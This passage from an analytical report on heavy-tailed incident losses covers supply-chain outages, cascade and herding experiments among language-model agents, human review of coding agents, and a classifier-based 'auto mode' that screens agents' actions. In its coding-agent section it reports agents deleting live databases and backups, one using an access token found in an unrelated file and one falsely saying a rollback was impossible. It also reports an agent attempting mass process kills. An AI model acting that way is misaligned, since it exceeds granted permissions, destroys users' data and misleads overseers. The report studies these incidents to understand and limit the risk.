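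The financial consequences did spread beyond the software's users, since a grounded plane also delays passengers and other firms. Parametrix, a company that models cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* breaks this down into $1.94 billion for health care, $1.15 billion for finance, $0.86 billion for air travel and smaller amounts elsewhere. But the total economic loss is only $1.7 billion in Johansmeyer's data set. The estimate for 500 companies is about three times as large as the one meant to cover every victim, and an error of that size could easily change the tail of a distribution fitted to such losses.

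Insured losses were much smaller, and Gorelick (2024) reports that insurance would not cover the vast majority of the damage. The estimates again vary widely:

| Source of estimate | Insured loss |
|---|---|
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion |
| CyberCube | $372 million to $1.4 billion |
| Parametrix (Fortune 500 only) | $540 million to $1.08 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | $1 billion to $3 billion |

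Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) explains its low figure partly by waiting periods, under which cyber policies typically pay nothing for the first 4 to 12 hours of an outage. The broker also estimated that the update affected fewer than 1 percent of companies with cyber insurance, according to the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man. Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024) reports that CyberCube said the event "does not come close" to the catastrophes for which leading insurers hold capital.

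The sizes of failures caused by software suppliers could have a heavy tail because suppliers' customer numbers do, just as blackout sizes may have one because city sizes do. But very few suppliers can reach millions of machines at once, so there would be too few of the largest failures to estimate a power-law exponent.

### NotPetya and failures that spread

In the NotPetya attack of June 2017, attackers hid destructive software in updates from a shared supplier, the maker of a Ukrainian accounting program, and the software then copied itself from machine to machine inside companies' networks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites research showing that the damage also passed along supply chains to firms that traded with the victims.

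The usual estimate of NotPetya's cost is $10 billion, from the White House. Johansmeyer considers it the most credible, although he once gave an offhand figure of $8 billion at a workshop. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Xtreme Edition* attributes to NotPetya nearly 20 percent of the $18 billion lost in about 100 extreme incidents, or roughly $3.5 billion. This figure may be lower because the study's database includes only documented losses.

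As in the cascade models, self-copying software produces a power law by itself only when r is close to 1. When r is well above 1, the size of an attack depends mostly on how many vulnerable machines it can reach, as in a common-mode failure. People can lower r during an attack. Henderson and colleagues note that as word of NotPetya spread, companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers.

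That reaction was possible because some companies had a warning. After the CrowdStrike update, so many machines failed at nearly the same time that the first crashes gave others little warning. Patching and separating networks can slow self-copying software, while releasing updates in stages limits the damage from a bad one. Staged updates might also have reduced the number of companies where NotPetya started, but not its spread within them.

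Contagion also concentrates losses in time. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) simulated an attack spreading among firms with an epidemiological model. In a portfolio of 621 insured firms, the chance that daily losses exceeded €1 million was negligible at the start, rose to 60 percent at the peak, and was negligible again by the end. The result shows how contagion thickens the tail of daily losses, but it does not show that the tail follows a power law.

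### What carries over to AI agents

Incidents without a human attacker can also have heavy-tailed losses. The negligent incidents in the table have alphas between 0.50 and 1.15, about the same range as the malicious ones, and the CrowdStrike update was an accident. Eling and colleagues suggest that negligence can expose everything in a system, whereas an attacker usually wants particular data. An agent with broad permissions that makes a mistake is in a similar position, so the absence of an attacker is no reason to expect a light tail.

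The risk from shared suppliers carries over most directly to AI agents. When many firms use the same model through an online service, its provider can change the model for all of them at once. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) simulated a banking system in which a few AI vendors served most banks. Because of this concentration, a fault at one vendor affected the whole system, and extreme losses rose at an increasing rate as patches took longer. The network was artificial, so the results show how such a failure could spread but not how likely it is.

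Relying on a large supplier can make ordinary incidents cheaper but the worst ones larger. *The drivers of cyber risk*, based on more than 100,000 incidents, found that firms using cloud services had lower costs, especially in small incidents. But it warns that relying on a few cloud providers is likely to increase tail risk. The same could happen with agents if large model providers are better than smaller rivals at preventing everyday errors. A fall in the average loss would then be poor evidence that very large losses had become less likely.

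A faulty model may behave differently from the CrowdStrike update, which crashed all the affected machines in the same obvious way. A change to a model might cause errors in only some tasks, so it would harm fewer users at first, but they might take longer to notice. Agent incidents would then have long reporting delays, as cyber incidents do, and a database would miss many of the most recent cases.

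The exponents are harder to apply to AI agents. Many come from counts of stolen records, and an agent that deletes files or sends payments does a different kind of damage. The exponents for financial losses are a closer guide, but they also reflect human choices, because attackers look for valuable targets, adapt to defences and often try to stay hidden. An agent's accidental errors need not be more common at firms with more to lose. The record of cyber incidents is more relevant when a person deliberately uses or manipulates agents to cause harm.

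NotPetya is a weaker guide to how failures might spread among agents. Its code ran in much the same way on every vulnerable machine, but a harmful instruction or false result passed between agents has an effect only if the next agent acts on it. r could be close to zero or well above 1, depending on how the agents check what they receive.

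## Experiments on cascades among language-model agents

Researchers can run the same group of AI agents thousands of times and log every message, which they can't do with a power grid. In such experiments, they have found heavy-tailed cascade sizes among language-model agents. But the tails end at fairly small sizes, and the researchers counted reasoning steps, errors and choices rather than measuring damage.

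### Reasoning cascades in groups of up to 512 agents

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) reports over 1.5 million coordination events from about 98,000 runs. In each run, a group of 8 to 512 identical agents worked on connected tasks from one of four benchmarks: GAIA (general questions), SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), REALM-Bench (planning) and MultiAgentBench (teamwork). Each group used one of seven communication layouts, ranging from a chain to one in which every agent could communicate with every other. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and every run stopped after 20 steps.

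The basic unit is a claim, which is one agent's proposed answer, critique or intermediate result. Agents can delegate part of a task, revise an earlier claim, contradict it, or merge several claims into one. A cascade is an original claim and all the claims that descend from it. The paper's worked example is a cascade of size five, in which one agent proposes a line of reasoning, another revises it, a third contradicts it, a further revision follows, and a final claim merges the previous three.

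Nothing in this definition requires a mistake. A cascade of 1,000 events could be a group making good progress on a hard problem.

| Measure of size | Threshold | Largest observed | Published density exponent | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All events in a cascade | 8 | 1,320 | 2.22 | 1.22 |
| Events in a tree of delegated subtasks | 5 | 118 | 2.28 | 1.28 |
| Revisions in a chain | 4 | 74 | 2.41 | 1.41 |
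| Agents contradicting the same claim | 4 | 83 | 2.16 | 1.16 |
| Claims combined in one merge | 3 | 33 | 2.71 | 1.71 |

Venkatesh and Cui say their exponents lie between 2 and 3. These are density exponents, so alpha lies between 1 and 2. An unbounded power law in that range has a finite mean but an infinite variance. Alpha falls outside the range for some combinations of task and layout. It is 0.82 for contradictions in planning tasks on a mesh network and 2.07 for merges in question answering on a chain.

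For all five measures, likelihood-ratio tests favoured a truncated power law over both a pure power law and a lognormal, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.006 for the lognormal comparison. The tests treat events as independent, but many came from the same run, so the true p-values are probably higher. No likelihood-ratio test has separated a power law from a lognormal for North American blackouts.

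A curve that fits better than a lognormal can still fit badly. The curve fitted to whole cascades would probably fail the goodness-of-fit test that Clauset and colleagues recommend. The largest gap between the observed and fitted probabilities is 0.035, but with 123,400 cascades above the threshold, chance would rarely produce a gap larger than 0.004. Chance could plausibly explain the observed gap only if those cascades carried no more information than about 1,500 independent ones.

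The fitted exponential cutoff for whole cascades, 57 events, is also hard to reconcile with the data. It implies that the largest of the 123,400 cascades should have around 350 events, but the largest had 1,320. A pure power law with the same alpha predicts about 240 cascades with more than 1,320 events, and there were none. The distribution therefore does have a cutoff, but it is probably well above 57. Pooling groups of 8 agents with groups of 512 may have caused the mismatch. The event counts in two of the paper's tables also disagree, with totals of 1.6 million and 1.3 million. The existence of a cutoff is more certain than the exact exponents.

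### Why some cascades grow so large

The proposed explanation is that claims with more activity attract more of it. In the model, the chance that an agent picks up a claim is proportional to x^β, where x is the claim's activity so far. If β is 0, agents choose among claims at random, and if β is 1, they are 100 times as likely to pick up a claim with 100 times as much activity.

Venkatesh and Cui estimate β at 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini, so a claim with 100 times as much activity is only about twice as likely to be chosen. In the standard model of growing networks, such weak attraction produces a stretched exponential, not a power law. Most of the heavy tail would then have to come from the other part of their model, a branching process in which each claim leads to about one more on average. They assume this near-critical rate without measuring it. Their alpha of 1.22 is also well above the 0.5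 expected for a branching process at its critical point.

Merges, which are meant to bring branches back together, make up 19 percent of the events in a median cascade but only 8 percent in the largest 1 percent of cascades, where delegations and contradictions make up 79 percent. In the runs with the most intense coordination, 68 percent of tasks failed. This correlation does not show that poor merging caused the failures, because harder tasks could lead to both more argument and more failure.

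The intervention is a better test. The software tracked how far merging had fallen behind in each cascade. When the shortfall passed a set level, it had an agent combine the latest version of each branch and sent the result to the other agents. In relative terms, task success rose by about 2 percent for question answering on a chain and 12 percent for planning in the most connected groups. The gains were largest where merging had lagged most, as the explanation predicts. However, each forced merge used an extra model call, so some of the gain may have come from the additional computation.

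The intervention left the middle of the size distribution almost unchanged but cut off the tail at a smaller size. Such a safeguard could prevent the largest cascades without changing alpha, so an analyst who tracked only alpha would miss its main effect.

The average size of the largest cascade grew as the number of agents to the power of 0.85, or about 34-fold between 8 and 512 agents. Venkatesh and Cui note that this exponent is close to the 0.82 that extreme-value theory predicts from their alpha. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the theory describes how the largest of many draws from an unbounded power law grows with the number of draws, not the number of agents. Larger groups also received more work (by the paper's formula, about 5 tasks for 8 agents and 105 for 512), so the results don't separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of adding work.

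Stronger models had heavier tails. Alpha was 1.22 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.74 for Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest of the four models tested, whose largest cascade had 440 events. GPT-4o-mini completed 48 percent of its tasks, compared with 27 percent for Qwen, so a heavy tail in reasoning activity is not by itself a sign of danger. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may delegate more or catch more of each other's mistakes.

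### Error avalanches in a single agent

A long task can also produce a cascade within one agent, because each step builds on earlier ones. In the conference paper *World Model Science*, Song and Cai (2027) examined this in puzzles, simulated customer service, household tasks, question answering and a grid-based simulation called the Game of Life. At each step, they compared the task's true state with the state implied by the agent's behaviour, and scored the difference from 0 to 1.

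An error avalanche is an unbroken run of steps whose scores exceed a fixed threshold. Its size is the sum of those scores. For example, with a threshold of 0.3 and scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the middle three steps form an avalanche of size 1.5.

An avalanche can be hard to notice because the agent may keep taking valid actions. A customer-service agent could issue a properly formatted refund for the wrong order. Song and Cai measure this mismatch by subtracting the accuracy of the agent's implied state from the validity of its action. A score of 1 means the action was valid but the implied state was completely wrong. For intermediate conclusions on GAIA, the score was 0.857.

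When Song and Cai added stress to 64-step puzzles, the share of runs that collapsed rose sharply. The level of added stress predicted collapse with an AUROC of 0.979. This is the probability that a randomly chosen collapsed run had more stress than a randomly chosen intact one, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing. In simulated retail customer service, they looked for early signs of stress that arose naturally during the task. These signs predicted later errors with an AUROC of only 0.616, about as well as task difficulty did.

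The puzzle result suggests that agents can have a tipping point, much as CASCADE does when its average load increases. But the researchers raised the stress themselves, so the result is not evidence of self-organized criticality. The weak result for natural stress gives little reason to think that normal working conditions push agents towards that point.

As the puzzles got longer, the largest avalanche grew from 7 to 490. Much of this growth follows from the definition of avalanche size, which increases by at most 1 per step and so cannot exceed the number of steps. An agent that goes wrong early and never recovers produces an avalanche almost as long as the task. The upper limit may therefore reflect when the task ended more than how far errors would otherwise have spread.

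The shape of the distribution is also uncertain. In the retail tasks, a lognormal and a truncated power law both fitted avalanche sizes better than a pure power law. Song and Cai also report an exponent of 1.52 for the puzzles, but this describes how errors correlate over time, so it cannot be converted into an alpha for avalanche size.

Simple persistence explains some of the clustering. Independent errors at the same average rate produced too few large bursts. A two-state Markov model, in which an agent is either on track or off track and has a fixed chance of switching at each step, came closer. The chance of switching is fixed, so the lengths of off-track spells have an exponential tail. If an agent had a 10 percent chance of recovering at each step, only about 1 spell in 190 would last more than 50 steps. Song and Cai conclude that their evidence does not support a universal or sharply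 defined critical regime.

### Herding after early choices

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents copy earlier choices even when those choices were largely accidental. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose unfamiliar songs in separate online markets. Some participants could see how often others had downloaded each song, and songs that gained an early lead tended to keep attracting downloads.

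The new experiment used 48 computer-generated songs, presented as titles and lyrics. Each agent chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. The agents had different ages, countries and favourite genres but within each population ran on the same model. For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 separate "worlds":

- **One independent world** had 1,440 agents, who saw nothing about earlier choices.
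- **Eight weak-influence worlds** had 720 agents each, who saw how many recommendations each song had received. The songs appeared in random order.
- **Eight strong-influence worlds** also had 720 agents each, but listed the most recommended songs first.

This made 168,480 agents in total. Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano. The other eight included GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

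For every model, recommendations in the influence worlds differed from those in the independent world. On a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the average shift was about nine times the human shift under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Under strong influence, models without reasoning shifted about three times as far as reasoning models. GPT-5's shift was close to the human one.

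The table shows how well two measures predicted a song's popularity. The first pair of rows uses the song's popularity in the independent world. The second pair uses its popularity among the first 30 participants to predict its popularity among all later participants.

| Correlation with popularity | Humans | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent world, weak influence | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
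| Independent world, strong influence | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| First 30 participants, weak influence | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| First 30 participants, strong influence | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

For the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents (4 percent of the total) in effect decided the outcome for the rest under strong influence. They predicted later popularity with a correlation of 0.998, but the correlation with the independent world was only 0.118.

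Human cascades usually corrected themselves. In 15 of the 16 human influence worlds, choices matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Some model worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The model cascades might still have corrected themselves in a longer experiment.

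The comparison with people is rough because Music Lab participants listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the tasks were identical. Models with higher scores on a general capability index herded less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between the index and the shift under strong influence. But Hashemi and colleagues warn that agents may influence each other more strongly when they can argue or have incentives to agree.

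The experiment shows that a few early choices can lead similar groups of agents to very different outcomes. A forecaster who treated the agents' decisions as independent would greatly underestimate this variation. The experiment does not provide a distribution of cascade sizes, because every agent takes part and each world produces one ranking of 48 songs.

It also separates herding from similarities that come from using the same model. On the Gini scale, where 0 means all songs are equally popular, the models averaged 0.446 in the independent worlds, compared with 0.187 for humans. The agents in these worlds could not have copied each other, so each model's preferences probably explain much of the concentration. A shared model could similarly lead many agents to make the same mistake, a common-mode failure.

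### Cascades on a social network for agents

The closest comparison outside the laboratory is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents launched in January 2026. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) reports a density exponent of 2.57, or an alpha of 1.57, for 10,323 cascades extracted from the site's first few weeks. Its test favoured a power law over a lognormal (p = 0.03).

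Their definition of a cascade weakens this result. A cascade is a set of posts from at least two agents that share a phrase of two to five words. Some phrases are far more common than others in any large body of text, so cascade sizes could have a heavy tail even if no agent had copied another.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) followed the site until October, collecting over 4 million posts and counting the comments on each. During the launch phase, the tail of the comment counts matched a pure power law with an alpha of about 1.0. Over the full eight months, alpha was about 1.22 for posts with at least 100 comments, but a lognormal or a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted better than a pure power law. A power law that fits the first weeks of a new system may therefore fit later data less well.

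They also tested whether discussions grew like a branching process at its critical point. If so, a discussion's depth (the length of its longest chain of replies) and width (the largest number of comments at any one level) would both grow as the square root of the total number of comments. On Moltbook, depth grew only as the total to the power of 0.1, while width grew as the total to the power of 1.1. Larger discussions mostly had more direct replies to the original post, not longer chains. However, this test covered only discussions with fewer than 100 comments, while the power-law fit used only those with 100 or more, so the cause of the largest discussions remains open.

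De Marzo and colleagues excluded 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded. These posts contained about half of all the stored comments. Excluding them makes sense in a study of ordinary conversation, but someone studying incidents would want to keep them. We also can't assume that agents on Moltbook acted without human direction, because the site could not verify this.

### What would connect cascade size to harm

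A large cascade must carry an error, and the error must affect what the agents do, before the cascade can cause harm. *From Spark to Fire* examines the spread of errors between agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) estimates the risk as

R ≈ β × ρ / δ,

where β is the rate at which an agent adopts an error from a neighbour and δ is the rate at which it corrects errors. (This β is unrelated to the one for attracting work.) The connectivity of the group, ρ, is 2 for agents in a ring and 511 for a fully connected group of 512. To keep R below 1 in the fully connected group, agents would have to correct errors more than 511 times as fast as they adopt them from any one neighbour. In the ring, twice as fast would be enough.

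Errors in the paper's experiments quickly saturated groups that were highly connected or depended on a central agent. If most errors spread this far, incident sizes do not follow a power law, just as they do not in CASCADE above its critical point. The baseline runs in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) used chains of two or three agents. Such chains can show whether an agent corrects an error, but they are far too short to show the tail of the size distribution.

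Even an error that spreads widely may do little harm. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into six kinds of agent workflow and predicted how much the final output would change. Across conditions, their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured changes. But they caution that their scores measure the response to an inserted error, not the probability that a task fails. Agents can also adopt and correct errors in different patterns and still reach the same final answer.

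We would need to know how damage grows with cascade size. If it grows as size to the power gamma, its alpha is the alpha for size divided by gamma. With the 1.22 that Venkatesh and Cui report for whole cascades, the possibilities are very different:

| Gamma | How damage grows | Alpha for damage | Mean, if the tail had no upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | With the square root of size | 2.44 | Finite |
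| 1 | In proportion to size | 1.22 | Finite |
| 2 | With the square of size | 0.61 | Infinite |

Gamma should be close to 1 for computing cost, because each event uses a limited amount of text. At GPT-4o-mini's launch prices, the largest cascade in the experiment would have cost less than two dollars to run. Nobody has measured gamma for more serious losses, and there may be no stable relationship between those losses and cascade size. One wrong payment could cost the same after three reasoning steps as after 1,000. The amount of money the agent could move would then determine the tail, as in the city-size explanation of blackouts.

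A more useful experiment would give agents realistic accounts, files and permissions in an isolated environment. Researchers could introduce an error, let the agents work, and record the size of the cascade, every change to an outside system and the cost of undoing each change. They would need many runs at each cascade size, because a few expensive actions could dominate the average cost.

Researchers should also vary the limits on the agents. Venkatesh and Cui stopped every run after 20 steps, and Song and Cai's avalanches could not continue after the task ended. These limits cut off the tail even if the errors would have continued. If doubling the number of steps also doubled the largest loss, the cutoff would come mainly from the step limit. Companies also limit their agents through budgets, permissions and human approval, but these limits differ from the laboratory's, so we cannot use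 the cutoffs measured so far to determine how large a real incident could become.

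## Coding agents in everyday use: human review and destructive errors

Coding agents write software, run commands and change live systems. They are among the most widely used AI agents, and human approval is one of the main limits on what they do. A reviewer with spare attention can stop a bad action before it takes effect, so that attention is comparable to spare line capacity in a power grid. However, an overloaded line fails and pushes its load onto other lines, whereas an overloaded reviewer lets more errors through. A shortage of attention should therefore make incidents more frequent, but it does not create a cascade by itself.

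### How much agents do without approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That can work for slow mistakes, but some of the deletions described below took only seconds.

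Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. In an exponential distribution with the same median, it would be seven and a half minutes. The time agents spend unattended therefore has a heavier tail than an exponential, although two points on the distribution are not enough to distinguish a power law from a lognormal. Long turns are most dangerous when damage grows with time, as in the earlier example of an agent that keeps corrupting records.

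Agents are also working closer to live systems. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the share of Claude Code sessions spent deploying, configuring or monitoring software rose from 14 to 21 percent between October 2025 and April 2026. An instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They also reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they read some things more closely than others.

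In a more direct test of attention from the same article, an outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, as we would expect if review capacity is limited. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so people who click through requests quickly may be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, and Anthropic was using the results to justify a product change.

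*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7 percent of respondents believed they read permission requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make the consequences clear. For instance, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script also approves whatever the script contains.

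Most agent actions still have some protection. In a sample of 998,481 actions from Anthropic's public interface for developers, a human appeared to be involved in 73 percent. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. A model made these judgements by looking at each action out of context.

### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect).

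| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Combining these figures gives a roughly ninefold rise in the number of changes that no human reviewed. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month both before and after, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers at this company were already close to the limit of how much careful review they could do.

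Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. Human review may have been catching few serious defects, or automated review may have caught them instead. In either case, the company lost little of its safety margin. He and colleagues interpret the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that many defects and incidents do not lead to reverts.

Reverts are also a poor measure of rare disasters. If 1 change in 50,000 caused a major outage, the whole data set would contain about four such changes, too few to show whether the rate had doubled. Even if the rate per change stayed the same, 3.1 times as many changes would cause 3.1 times as many outages. The flat revert rate is good news about ordinary errors, but it doesn't measure how much protection remains against an unusual one. A power grid can likewise lose much of its spare capacity with little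 change in its everyday faults.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found the same pattern beyond this company, in public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36 percent as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had written on all changes in early 2024. For changes without detectable AI use, the figure was 46 percent. The share of those changes that received a review stayed at about 80 percent, so counting reviews alone would have missed much of the decline.

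### Four destructive errors

Four well-documented incidents show what happens when a bad action gets through. The press covered them because they were dramatic, so they are not a representative sample.

| Incident | Size | Who was affected | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Records on over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | One customer | A rollback restored the data |
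| Amazon Web Services, December 2025 | 13 hours | Users of one service in one region | The fault stayed within that service |
| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | 120,000 lost orders | Shoppers in several countries | Not reported |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Three months of bookings, missing for about three days | One software firm and its customers | The hosting company recovered the data |

Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, a platform for building apps. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. SaaStr mainly blames a design in which the development and live versions of the app shared one database. The agent had also changed code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. After the deletion, the agent wrote that a rollback was impossible,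 but Lemkin said in a later post, reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked.

CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* recounts a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused an Amazon Web Services outage by choosing to "delete and re-create the environment". Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions. It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer inquired about it. The Decoder adds that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require. The Financial Times's account and Amazon's could both be true, since an agent can take a destructive step only if its permissions allow it.

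NDTV reports that an outage of Amazon's online store on 2 March 2026, triggered partly by Amazon's AI tool Q, caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), Amazon said that only one of its recent incidents involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. This is a borderline agent incident, because a person took the harmful action. On 5 March, another outage led to 6.3 million lost orders, more than 50 times as many as on 2 March, after someone deployed a change without following a formal process. Both outages were large because so many people shop at Amazon, but if the 2 March outage was the one that involved AI, the far larger one was an ordinary human failure.

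**PocketOS** is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Crane, was using the built-in agent in Cursor, a code editor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how the agent ran into a mismatched credential during routine work in a test environment. It searched for another credential, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived at rental counters and the firms had no record of their bookings.

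The newest backup that PocketOS could find was three months old. Abdelwahab gives the hosting company Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token could access everything in the customer's account, although narrower tokens were available. Railway also keeps off-site backups for disasters, and Tom's Hardware reports that it had recovered the data by 27 April. An analyst counting lost records would have found a large loss on 25 April but might have found almost none on 28 April. The hours of disruption would be the same on either date.

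### Does freedom expand until something breaks?

In OPA, a power grid model, growing demand uses up spare capacity until blackouts prompt upgrades. Coding agents would follow a similar cycle only if users gave them more freedom while nothing went wrong and someone tightened the limits after an incident.

There is fair evidence that users review agents' actions less over time. They approve more actions automatically as they gain experience, and they keep adding permanent exceptions. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These trends don't show that users relaxed their review because they had seen no accidents. They may want fewer interruptions, or find that newer models need less correction.

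The incidents also led to new limits. The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive saying that the company had started separating live from development databases, and Replit still keeps them separate. Amazon Web Services began requiring peer review for access to live systems. Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours, and after the PocketOS incident it applied the same delay to deletion commands sent by software. As in OPA, each upgrade strengthened the part that had failed. The lesson spread slowly, since Railway still let software delete instantly nine months after the Replit incident.

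These changes made mistakes harder to commit or easier to undo, but they did not necessarily make users more cautious. Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than others did. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, so the finding does not show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. It is still evidence against a simple version of the loop in which people become more cautious after hearing of an accident. A better test would track how often the same users switch on automatic approval before and after an agent damages their work.

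Some safety improvements were not prompted by a public disaster. In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode, in which a second model checks risky actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or unauthorised. It became the default for new sessions on several plans in August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites approval fatigue and an internal log of errors, such as deleted code branches and an attempt to alter a live database. Small incidents therefore influenced the design.

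Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, auto mode missed 17 percent. Among real-world sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of that gap may come from differences in the users and their tasks.

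But auto mode also gives agents more freedom. Anthropic says it lets them work longer without interruption, and that business users who adopt it produce about 25 percent more pull requests. In the experiment, people missed 86 percent of dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11 percent. At those rates, agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands for auto mode to miss as many as people do. An increase that large seems unlikely in the short run, so the number of incidents should fall.

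In the OPA blackout model, preventing small blackouts eventually made large ones more common. Large agent errors could likewise become more common if users who rarely see small errors give agents access to more valuable systems. No study here measures whether users do this, but agents can already have broad access. Inside Anthropic, auto mode blocked an agent's attempt to kill processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs. The agent had also queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of AI chips.

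Safety work can also use up the capacity to test changes. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and other organisations. AI tools had found many security flaws, and organisations were racing to fix them. A congressional official quoted in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) said they were pushing through more patches at once than "the system was designed for". On this account, people deployed the faulty patches, so these were not agent incidents. The outages do suggest that AI can lead organisations to make changes faster than they can test them.

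The evidence supports each half of the loop, but not the balance that OPA predicts. Coding agents have not been in wide use long enough, and companies have changed the safeguards too often, for anyone to tell whether they are settling near a limit.

### Similar accidents with separate causes

The deletions look like independent accidents. In each, one agent was working on one customer's task, and its error did not cause another agent to fail, so the propagation rate between agents, r, was effectively zero. The PocketOS deletion also harmed businesses that relied on the software, but the damage did not spread beyond them. Later cases fit the same description. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before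 release* describes the loss of months of work on a television series. The July 2026 break-in differs from these cases because many agents acted together.

These accidents were independent but involved similar weaknesses. Several of the agents had access to a live system they didn't need for their task, and some victims lacked a recent, easily accessible backup. The failures came months apart because each needed its own trigger. A common-mode failure such as the faulty CrowdStrike update would have hit many customers on the same day.

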